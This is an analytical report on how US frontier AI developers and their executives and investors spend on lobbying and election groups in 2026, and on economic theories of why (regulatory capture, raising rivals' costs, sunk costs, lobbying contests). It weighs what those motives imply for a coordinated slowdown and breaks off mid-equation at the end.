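# Why AI developers spend money on politics, and what their motives mean for a coordinated slowdown

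## How AI developers spend money on politics, and how much

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now spend heavily on politics in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all pay lobbyists in Washington. Since August 2025, some of these companies, and some of their executives and investors, have also funded groups that support or attack candidates over AI policy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by a nonprofit that wants stricter campaign finance law, puts the industry's contributions to such groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections at more than $180 million. Much of the argument is about how strictly Congress should regulate the most capable models and whether a national law should override state AI laws (known as preemption).

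Several of the people behind the spending also say that developers should agree to improve AI more slowly. Such an agreement would need governments to enforce it, or at least to allow it, so these people are paying to influence the governments their proposal depends on. Whether their money makes a slowdown more likely depends a good deal on why they spend it.

### The channels, and who must disclose what

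Lobbying is the best documented way AI developers spend money on politics. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to contact members of Congress, their staff or senior executive branch officials more than once for a client, and who spends at least a fifth of the time worked for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Under the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company with its own lobbyists must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an outside lobbying firm once it expects to earn more than $3,500 a quarter from one client.

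Each registrant then files a quarterly report with the client's name, the lobbyists' names, the general issues, the chambers and agencies they approached, and total lobbying income or expenses. A company does not have to say how it divided the money among issues or which side of a bill it took. The totals seem fairly sound. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked a sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document the dollar figure in 94 percent of all quarterly reports. The audit does not look for people who should have registered but did not.

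A chief executive who meets senators a few times a quarter would normally fall short of the one-fifth test, so the company would not name them in its report. The company should still include the cost of the executive's time in its total, according to State and Federal Communications (2012), a compliance advisory firm. *All politics is local, but lobbying is federal and local* (2017) warns that a reporting option in the Act undermines the validity of the data. The option lets companies use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state-level work, so two companies with the same effort in Washington can report different sums.

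Companies also lobby through trade associations, which file their own reports. Members should also count the share of their dues that pays for lobbying in their own reported totals. But an association has to name a member as an affiliated organisation only if the member contributes more than $5,000 to its lobbying in a quarter and actively takes part in planning that lobbying. Paying dues alone doesn't meet this test. The Data Center Coalition, for example, reported $420,000 in lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of its members wanted the increase.

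Election money follows different rules, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects the reports. A corporation may not give its own funds to a federal candidate, but it may run a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from executives, other staff and shareholders and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. The PAC must name anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. Executives and other employees can also give to candidates directly, within a limit, and campaigns must report the names and employers of all but small donors. Registered lobbyists and their employers must also report their political contributions separately every six months. GAO estimated that 7 percent of those reports left out at least one contribution.

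A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, from companies as well as individuals, as long as it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must name its donors to the FEC. A 501(c)(4) group, an advocacy nonprofit that may do some election work, does not have to name its donors publicly. The two often operate as a pair. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the filing lists the nonprofit as the donor, so readers cannot trace the money to the nonprofit's own donors.

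### Federal lobbying in 2026

The table shows what the main AI companies reported spending in 2026. Most first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Nvidia's comes from a list by the reform group Issue One in The Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*. The second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta's third-quarter total comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). For the same quarter, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives one combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

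| Federal lobbying, $ million | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | in the combined row |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | in the combined row |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | in the combined row |
| Those three combined | 3.9 | 4.42 | about 7.5 (POGO's count, probably too high) |
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two younger developers, started with little lobbying spending. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). It spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's first-quarter spending rose from $560,000 in 2025 to $1 million in 2026. Meta spent far more than either, with $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry,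 according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

These totals cover more than AI safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, military procurement and AI in health care among Anthropic's subjects for the second quarter. OpenAI's included copyright, cloud computing and privacy, and Meta's included child safety online and energy infrastructure. Some of the growth in Anthropic's spending also coincided with its dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models, and with the Commerce Department's decision in June to impose export controls on the company, which took its models offline. Problems like these would lead a company to hire lobbyists whatever it thought about regulation.

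POGO reports that the three companies spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for those months add up to $4.42 million, an unexplained difference of roughly $1.7 million. The lower figure looks right for what the companies reported. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* relays half-year totals from the Financial Times of $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, which are in line with the table.

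The most likely explanation is double counting. When a company hires an outside lobbying firm, the firm reports the fee as income, and the company includes the same fee in its expenses. Anyone who adds up both sets of reports counts the fee twice. In *Income vs Expenses*, Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, a group that compiles these records, warns users of lobbying data about this mistake. If so, the three companies paid outside firms about $1.7 million in the second quarter, which is plausible but still an inference. POGO's growth rate could still be about right if outside firms kept a steady share of the work. Growth of 22 percent from $4.42 million would then put the three companies' combined third-quarter spending at about $5.4 million, a little below Meta's alone.

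Some larger figures in circulation cover more than AI developers' spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025 for work related to AI, but that total covers clients in every industry. It also can't isolate spending on AI, since most lobbying reports list several issues and outsiders can't tell how much was spent on each. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* similarly counts more than 3,500 people who reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025, many of them for hospitals, banks or broadcasters. Fortune (2026) gives a narrower count of 307 lobbyists employed by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026.

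### The election groups

Reports on election groups tend not to distinguish between the money a donor has pledged, the money a group has raised and the money it has spent on candidates, although these amounts differ greatly.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is the biggest of the new super PACs. It favours rapid AI development, lighter regulation and a single national framework. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI start-up Perplexity, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Leading the Future as modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a very large fund to punish candidates who opposed its preferred rules and reward friendly ones in both parties.

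Leading the Future passes much of its money to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, and is linked to a 501(c)(4) group called Build American AI. The advertising is tailored to local voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad in Utah that praised a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another ad in Texas that promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

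Leading the Future raised $50.1 million in 2025, according to its filings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that it raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. That makes about $75 million by the end of March, but that spring the network announced a total of more than $140 million. The larger figure includes affiliated groups, and it may also include gifts that were only promised or that arrived after March. Outsiders cannot tell from FEC records, because Build American AI does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future also moved $33 million to affiliates in the first half of 2026, so adding up the receipts of every committee in the network counts that money twice.

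Public First was set up months after Leading the Future to counter it. Unlike Leading the Future, it is centred on a nonprofit, Public First Action. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead this 501(c)(4) group, which argues for AI safety rules and stronger oversight. Public First also has three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan.

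Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and another $20 million in late July, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. (Earle calls the group a super PAC, which it is not.) The $40 million is more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that, before the second gift, the group said it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic was the only donor it had disclosed, so the public cannot identify who gave about three quarters of that money.

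Sledge notes that Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go to elections. The nonprofit still spends on elections, and gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Both can be true if the election money came from other donors. But such a restriction limits election spending less than it seems to, because a large gift for advocacy lets the group keep its unrestricted dollars for campaigns.

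The super PACs on this side also take donations from individuals, and they do have to name those donors. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

At the end of June, Leading the Future held $31.5 million and Public First's three super PACs held about $2.1 million between them. The second figure greatly understates Public First's funds. Carson had said in the spring that the nonprofit held more than $50 million, and that money doesn't appear in the super PACs' balances until the nonprofit transfers it.

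The two networks spent much less on candidates than they raised. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against a single candidate in New York, and then became cautious. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The same analysis found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the general election lost.

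Meta runs its own committees, which focus mainly on state politics. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, a bipartisan super PAC that opposes what Meta considers burdensome state AI bills. It has since committed $65 million in connection with Forge the Future, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. Axios lists the two sums separately, but they may overlap, because a company's announced budget for its whole network can include money it has already given. The total may therefore be less than $110 million. Meta has also pledged tens of millions to a fourth committee, which works on state races in California. These sums are company funds and mostly commitments. A count of spending on congressional races would miss most of what they pay for.

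### Whose money it is

Newspapers often call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC" or something similar, which is imprecise. Its donors include Brockman, who gave his own money, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor with stakes in many AI companies and its own reasons to want light regulation. OpenAI is not among the donors that Axios names, and some of its employees have given to the other side. "Anthropic's super PAC" is also wrong, because the company gave to a nonprofit that cannot use the money for elections, while Amodei and other staff personally gave to a super PAC. Of the three developers, only Meta plainly funds super PACs from its own treasury. The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million figure combines spending by all of these donors.

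A gift from Brockman is good evidence of what he wants. Because he is OpenAI's president, it is also some evidence, though weaker, of what OpenAI would accept in a negotiation. An investor's gift is weaker evidence still, because the investor may care about companies that no agreement among frontier developers would cover.

There are four main explanations for the spending, and all four could apply to a single payment. Developers and their investors may be protecting profits and the money they have already put into models and data centres. They may be spending because their rivals do, and they would lose influence if they alone stopped. They may be using the spending as a signal, to persuade officials, voters, staff or investors that they are a certain kind of company. Or they may sincerely want the policies for their effects on the world, regardless of any effect on their own business.

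These four motives lead to different expectations about a coordinated slowdown, in which developers would have to give up revenue and trust competitors to do the same. A developer that spends to protect profits has reason to support only limits that cost it little or hurt competitors more, and to spend money weakening the rest. Developers that spend merely to keep up with each other might welcome a deal that binds everyone. If a developer spends to send a signal, its support for a slowdown may last only as long as its audience favours one. A developer that spends out of sincere belief could support or oppose a slowdown, depending on the belief. Leading the Future's organisers, for example, present rapid development as vital to competition with China, and a donor who believes this would oppose a slowdown even at a financial loss.

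## The view that developers spend to protect profits and past investments

The simplest explanation for the spending is that developers and investors expect to get back more than they put in, as with any business investment. People who hold this view disagree about what the money is for. Some think AI companies are spending to prevent regulation, while others think at least one company, Anthropic, is spending to bring it about.

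### Paying to block rules, or to get them

The Campaign Legal Center thinks AI developers spend on politics to keep rules weak. Its case study describes "Big AI" as a very small group of companies, executives and investors whose profits depend on how governments regulate the technology. It says the industry began spending heavily in late 2024 to court the incoming Trump administration, gained influence over policy in return, and then turned to Congress, as oil and drug companies had done for decades. This account doesn't fit Anthropic well, because the company's largest gifts went to Public First Action, which wants stricter rules.

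Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, makes a similar argument about state laws. Its *$1.1 Billion in Big Tech Political Spending Fuels Attacks on State AI* links the money to an attempt by Republicans in Congress to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and to White House plans for an executive order against state AI rules. The $1.1 billion is Big Tech's total political spending, so it doesn't show how much went to fighting AI laws. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) says polls have shown for years that the public wants regulation, yet Congress "has failed to regulate AI in any meaningful way". Public Citizen also found that the number of lobbyists working on AI grew by nearly 170 percent over three years. They work overwhelmingly for corporate interests, according to Moore (2026) in *AI Boom on K Street*. The gap between public opinion and law is suggestive, but Congress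 often fails to act on what the public wants, with or without an industry campaign.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, made the opposite charge in October 2025. In a post on X quoted by Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. According to Gizmodo, the accusation is that Anthropic poses as the company that favours regulation so that it can push policies that benefit it and stifle newcomers. Other critics have continued to make this charge. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative commentary from December, asks who would gain most from the federal powers over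 AI development that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's positions. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, also defended the company as "one of the good guys". Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Since nearly everyone in the quarrel had money at stake, it is better to look at the mechanism they were arguing about.

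### How a company can gain from regulation

The idea behind Sacks's charge comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation is usually something an industry obtains for itself, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Stigler treated regulation as something that politicians supply and industries demand. A government can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors, and the industry can offer politicians money and votes in return.

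The public is at a disadvantage in this trade because its losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people one dollar a year and ten companies share the proceeds equally. Each company gains $30 million a year and has a strong reason to defend the rule, while no member of the public has much reason to fight it. Dickinson, who opposes most laws written for a particular technology, expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

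Political scientists now use the term regulatory capture more broadly than Stigler did. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome that results from industry influence on policymakers and goes against the public interest. This definition excludes lobbying that fails and lobbying that produces a good law. Rules that are too weak can count, and so can having no rules, so the Campaign Legal Center and Sacks are both in effect accusing someone of attempted capture. Wei and colleagues also question how sincere some of these accusations are, since companies and investors have tended to make them when it served their interests.

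The mechanism in Sacks's version is raising rivals' costs, where a company backs a rule that costs it money because the rule costs its competitors more. Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied this to AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. Much of the cost of complying with a rule doesn't grow with sales, so it weighs more heavily on small companies.

Suppose a law requires every developer to run safety tests and publish reports, which costs each of them $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a large developer with $20 billion in revenue. For a small one with $100 million, it is 20 percent, which may be more than its whole profit. If the small developer closes and the large one takes over 60 percent of its sales at a 50 percent profit margin, the large developer earns an extra $30 million a year. After the $20 million compliance cost, it is $10 million better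 off than without the law. But if most of the small developer's customers go elsewhere and the large one takes over only 20 percent of the sales, it earns an extra $10 million, which leaves it $10 million worse off after compliance.

So a large company that can afford to comply with a rule it asked for will gain from it only if the rule applies to smaller competitors and hurts them badly enough to change what they sell. Those competitors' customers also have to move to the large company.

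Lawmakers tend to exempt developers below a threshold of computing power or revenue from rules for frontier AI. If the threshold falls between the two companies in the example, the large developer pays $20 million and the small one pays nothing, which gives the small one a cost advantage. However, Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that catches only the most advanced models today will later catch many ordinary ones, including models from small firms that might be unable to comply. An incumbent could therefore still hope to gain, but only after paying the compliance costs alone for some time.

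Compliance costs also add little to the barriers that already exist at the frontier. One economist Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the idea of building regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Vipra and Korinek argue that the market tends towards a few large producers even without regulation, because training a leading model costs a great deal and running it for one more customer costs little. They expect fiercer competition among models behind the frontier, and a fixed compliance cost could do more to reduce the number of developers there.

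Vipra and Korinek also warn that rules OpenAI's researchers proposed, such as limits on the use of large amounts of computing power, would be easier for established companies to meet "no matter what the intentions are". Regulators should therefore worry about the effect on competition even if the company is sincere. But evidence that a rule would help a company does not show that the company wanted it for that reason. The same difficulty arises with tobacco and chemical firms that asked for regulation.

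### Lobbying as an investment

Whether a company wants to block a rule or obtain one, the calculation has the same form. The expected return on political spending is

expected return = (change in the odds of the law) × (what the law would cost the company) − (the outlay).

For a law that the company wants, the second term is what it would gain.

Suppose a bill would cost a developer $2 billion while in force and has a 30 percent chance of passing. If the developer could reduce that chance to 28 percent by spending $10 million on lobbying and advertising, its expected loss would fall by $40 million (2 percent of $2 billion), for a net return of $30 million. It would break even if the spending reduced the chance by only half a percentage point. No one can measure a change that small, so a company may reasonably spend for years without learning whether the money has had any effect. Outsiders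 can't learn this either, so they have reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the precise rate of return.

The same calculation is even more lopsided for the industry. According to the Campaign Legal Center, OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. A law that took 1 percent off their combined value would cost their owners about $20 billion. The $180 million that AI donors have given to super PACs and nonprofits would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such a law by 0.9 of a percentage point. The comparison is rough because the donors and the owners of those two companies are not the same people.

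That mismatch is also a weak point in the investment view. When an industry defeats a law, every company in it benefits, including those that paid nothing. A company that would get a tenth of the benefit should count only that tenth when deciding what to give, and would rather someone else paid. If donors act out of self-interest, they should therefore spend less in total than would be worthwhile for the industry, and most of the money should come from the few with the most to lose. AI election money does come mainly from a few donors, though that would also be true if a few rich people just held strong opinions.

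### Tullock's puzzle

If political spending earns such good returns, companies ought to spend far more. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million and federal spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions to the interests they affected. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) repeated the comparison with figures for 2000. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. Crop producers and processors gave $3.3 million, and the government provided $22.1 billion in commodity loans and price supports.

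Sugar is the most extreme of their examples. By one estimate, $192,000 in contributions saved the industry's subsidy in a 1985 vote, and the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years. If returns like that were normal, many more companies would contribute. But 40 percent of the Fortune 500 had no PAC, and the average corporate PAC contribution to a legislator was about $1,400, well below the legal limit of $10,000.

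Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most campaign giving is a form of consumption. Individuals gave almost $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections. They gave about $115 each, which is far too little to buy a private benefit. They gave because they cared about the cause, found the election exciting or had a friend who asked, much as they might give to a charity. Companies did appear to give with a return in mind, but they gave little because they got little in return, since politicians could raise enough from other donors.

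They support this with a review of nearly 40 earlier articles on whether contributions affect how members of Congress vote. In about three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. Ansolabehere and colleagues also tested this on the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's scores for how often each member voted as it wanted. In the simplest version of the test, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, whereas replacing the member with one from the other party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each legislator's votes only with that legislator's votes in other years, the effect disappeared.

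This is good evidence that ordinary contributions rarely buy votes, but it applies less well to the AI groups. The study predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, after which companies and wealthy individuals became a major source of election money through super PACs. The typical donor in 2000 gave $115, while most of the money in the AI networks comes from donors giving millions. Consumption could still explain some of these gifts. The 94 top executives in the study gave about 0.05 percent of their annual pay to politics, and a similar share of wealth could be a very large donation for the founder of a company worth hundreds of billions. Consumption doesn't explain gifts from a company's own treasury as easily.

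Studies of recorded votes also miss most of what a donor might want. A company may care more about the wording of a bill, or about a bill that never reaches a vote. Super PACs can also influence legislators through the threat of spending. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) describes the AI money as partly a way of sending a message. Tech Oversight quotes Issue One's warning that the industry is preparing to "discipline candidates who might restrain their power". If a legislator drops a bill after seeing what happened to a colleague in New York, the donor benefits without spending more money, and election records show no spending against that legislator. This would help explain why small sums might be enough, although such deterrence is very hard to document.

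Politicians can make threats too. Ansolabehere and colleagues discuss models in which legislators hint at regulation or hostile oversight unless an industry contributes. A company might then pay a lot and get little in return except being left alone. Some of the AI companies' gifts to President Trump's inauguration may fit this pattern, especially as the Campaign Legal Center describes the fundraising as an invitation to bribery. The companies would still be spending to protect their profits, but under pressure from politicians.

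By Tullock's measure, whether the AI industry's political spending is large depends on what it is compared with. The Campaign Legal Center puts the revenue of the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some counts, above $100 billion in 2026. The $180 million in election-related gifts is about 0.4 percent of the first figure and 0.2 percent of the second. In 2000, defence contractors and their staff gave about 0.01 percent of what the Pentagon spent on procurement, so the AI industry gives a lot relative to its present income. But the same gifts are about 0.01 percent of the nearly $2 trillion value of OpenAI and Anthropic. This comparison is closer to what Tullock had in mind because it reflects the future profits that owners could lose, and on that measure the puzzle is as strong for AI as it was for sugar.

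Cryptocurrency businesses have given more corporate money this year than AI companies. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counts $189 million from cryptocurrency businesses, 37 percent of the corporate money in its tally. The tally covers gifts from companies, so it leaves out individual donors like Brockman.

### Three different sunk costs

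People often say that AI companies are defending the large sums they have already invested. This can mean several things, only one of which describes a mistake by the companies.

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. The sunk cost fallacy is continuing to spend because of what has already been spent. A developer would commit it by fighting a rule only to keep a $10 billion data centre from looking like a waste. Executives who staked their reputations on the data centre might well do this, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from a rational motive.

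Suppose the data centre will earn $2 billion a year for another five years, but only $500 million a year if a new law limits what the developer may run there. The law would cost the developer $7.5 billion in lost earnings, so it makes sense to pay lobbyists to prevent it. The $10 billion construction cost does not affect this decision, because the loss would be the same if the building had cost $1 billion or $50 billion.

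Building the data centre still changes the developer's incentives. Before building it, the developer could have responded to the law by investing elsewhere. Afterwards, it owns specialised buildings and chips that may have no other use nearly as profitable, so it can rationally have much stronger reasons to oppose the law. The same is true of a trained model that a new rule would stop the developer from selling. Long contracts for computing power and construction loans add to the pressure, and these are not sunk costs, because the developer still has to make the payments.

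A developer with this motive should care about the details of a rule. It should object much less if the rule exempts existing facilities, or lets the developer use them to run older models while training stops. A developer that keeps spending only because it has already spent so much has less reason to change its mind when its future earnings are safe or already lost.

The third kind of sunk cost is the cost of starting to lobby. A company has to spend money finding lobbyists, teaching them its business and learning which officials matter, and it can't get that money back if it stops. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) models a company that begins lobbying only when the expected benefit exceeds this entry cost. Once it has paid, the company has a reason to continue even in a year when it has little to gain, because stopping would mean paying again to restart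 later. Experience may also make its lobbying more effective.

They tested the model on 3,260 publicly traded American companies between 1998 and 2006. Only 10 percent lobbied in any of those years. But a company that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next, and in a typical year 96 percent of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

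Some companies might have lasting reasons to lobby, whether or not they lobbied the year before. Kerr and colleagues therefore estimated how much lobbying in one year raises the chance of lobbying the next, after allowing for firm size, research spending, imports in the industry and permanent differences between firms. One method put the effect at 65 percentage points. Another put it at 44 points, which is too low because the method has a known downward bias. Neither method fully separates the cost of starting to lobby from benefits that carry over from one year to the next.

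A 2004 change in immigration rules provided a more direct test. The limit on H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreign workers, fell sharply. Companies that were already lobbying on other subjects began lobbying on immigration, but companies that had never lobbied did not start, even when they depended heavily on the visas.

OpenAI and Anthropic have now paid their entry costs. If they behave like the companies in the sample, they will keep lobbying after the bills that first worried them have failed, and they can move the same staff to later issues. Continued lobbying in 2028 would therefore not by itself show that a developer faces a threat to its profits. Their lobbying operations are also no longer small. Microsoft, the biggest spender in the sample, averaged about $6.4 million a year, and Anthropic's reports for the first half of 2026 imply about $7 million a year,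 before adjusting for inflation.

AI donors, though, are unusual in spending more on elections than on lobbying. Kerr and colleagues note that lobbying spending in the United States was about nine times as large as campaign contributions. One possible reason for the difference is that relationships with officials take years to build, and a young company can get attention faster by funding an election group.

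### Influence that costs little

Companies may also spend little on politics because they have cheaper ways to get what they want. Wei and colleagues asked about these in 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone at companies that develop general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industries influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI and whether anything was missing.

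| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | meetings, dinners and events with officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | withholding or selecting facts about models | 9 |
| Status | officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
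| Media capture | influence through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | money or favours for politicians | 4 |

Most of the items in the table never appear in lobbying reports. Donations ranked low, but the interviews took place a year and a half before Leading the Future was founded, and one additional expert expected donations to become important.

Most of the interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, which is closer to the Campaign Legal Center's worry than to Sacks's. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors. One of the three thought this was not yet a goal because developers hadn't turned their models into successful businesses, a reason that no longer holds. Others gave different reasons a company might support regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want the law to require what they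 already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. A policy analyst thought some companies could sincerely want to protect public safety.

These are the informed opinions of a small group of experts, some of whom the researchers already knew or found through contacts. They show where experts saw influence but can't show how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe the industry's control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law.

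Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety and privacy technology can serve some of the same purposes as lobbying. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing future laws. An example of avoidance is a messaging company that encrypts messages so that even it cannot read them, which protects users' privacy and also saves the company the expense of answering government demands for the contents.

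Yew and Judge's main example of changing the law is AI evaluations, the tests that developers use to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Several developers have promised to add particular safeguards if a model reaches a given level of ability on such tests. Yew and Judge argue that developers present the tests as rigorous when explaining these voluntary promises, but emphasise how immature the tests are when governments propose binding rules. Amodei, commenting in 2024 on a California bill, called the newness of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had described risk evaluations as "nascent" the year before. Yew and Judge compare self-regulation, which leaves less for the government to do, to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to consume.

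Yew and Judge's argument is about how the safety measures affect regulation. They do not claim that the measures fail to work or that the companies' stated reasons are false, and the quotations fit an honest motive just as well. Tests can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions and still too crude to write into law. There would be better grounds for suspicion if a developer kept calling the science immature long after the tests had become reliable.

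### What self-interest predicts

The profit view has a serious problem: it can explain almost any behaviour. A developer that opposes a bill can be described as avoiding costs, one that supports it as burdening competitors, and one that stays silent as letting others pay for the fight. The Campaign Legal Center and Sacks each use one part of this explanation to make nearly opposite accusations. Testing the view requires working out which rules help which companies before looking at what the companies did.

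This view leads to some fairly clear predictions. If a rule imposes the same fixed cost on every developer, the largest should mind it least, and start-ups and their investors should fight it. If a rule applies only above a high threshold, frontier developers should oppose it and everyone below the threshold should be unconcerned. All model developers should prefer rules that put the duties on the businesses that use their models. Vipra and Korinek report that Google and Microsoft pressed for this in the European Union. A developer should also welcome laws that require what it already does.

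Support for preemption is weaker evidence of a developer's motives. Any company that sells across the country saves money by following one set of rules instead of fifty, so both a cynical developer and a public-spirited one could want a national law. It is more useful to know how strict a national law each would accept in exchange for preemption. The best evidence against the profit view would be a company backing a rule that costs it more than its competitors, with no identifiable benefit to make up for the cost.

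The simple version of this view does not easily explain the political spending linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies sell similar products, have similar valuations and depend on huge amounts of computing power, so most rules should affect them in much the same way. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund Leading the Future, and Anthropic has funded the network that opposes it. The profit motive could still explain this if Anthropic earns more from a reputation for safety, or already does more of what new laws would require. Brockman may also have been acting on his own views when he gave his own money. Each of these explanations is plausible, but each needs evidence beyond the fact that both sides want to make money.

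The researcher Molly White offers another possibility. She told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". If she is right, the two sides could be spending for profit even where the rules would affect them equally, because each wants to avoid losing to the other.

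## The view that each side spends because its rivals do

White's comparison suggests a motive for spending even when neither side expects an overall gain. A developer may think political spending is mostly a waste and still pay, because if it alone stopped, the people it disagrees with would win. Gordon Tullock, who had earlier raised the puzzle about campaign money, published the standard model of this situation, the lobbying contest, in 1980.

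### The lobbying contest

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth V to whichever of them wins, such as getting its own version of a law. Side A spends x, side B spends y, and neither gets its money back. Each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending, so A's expected gain is
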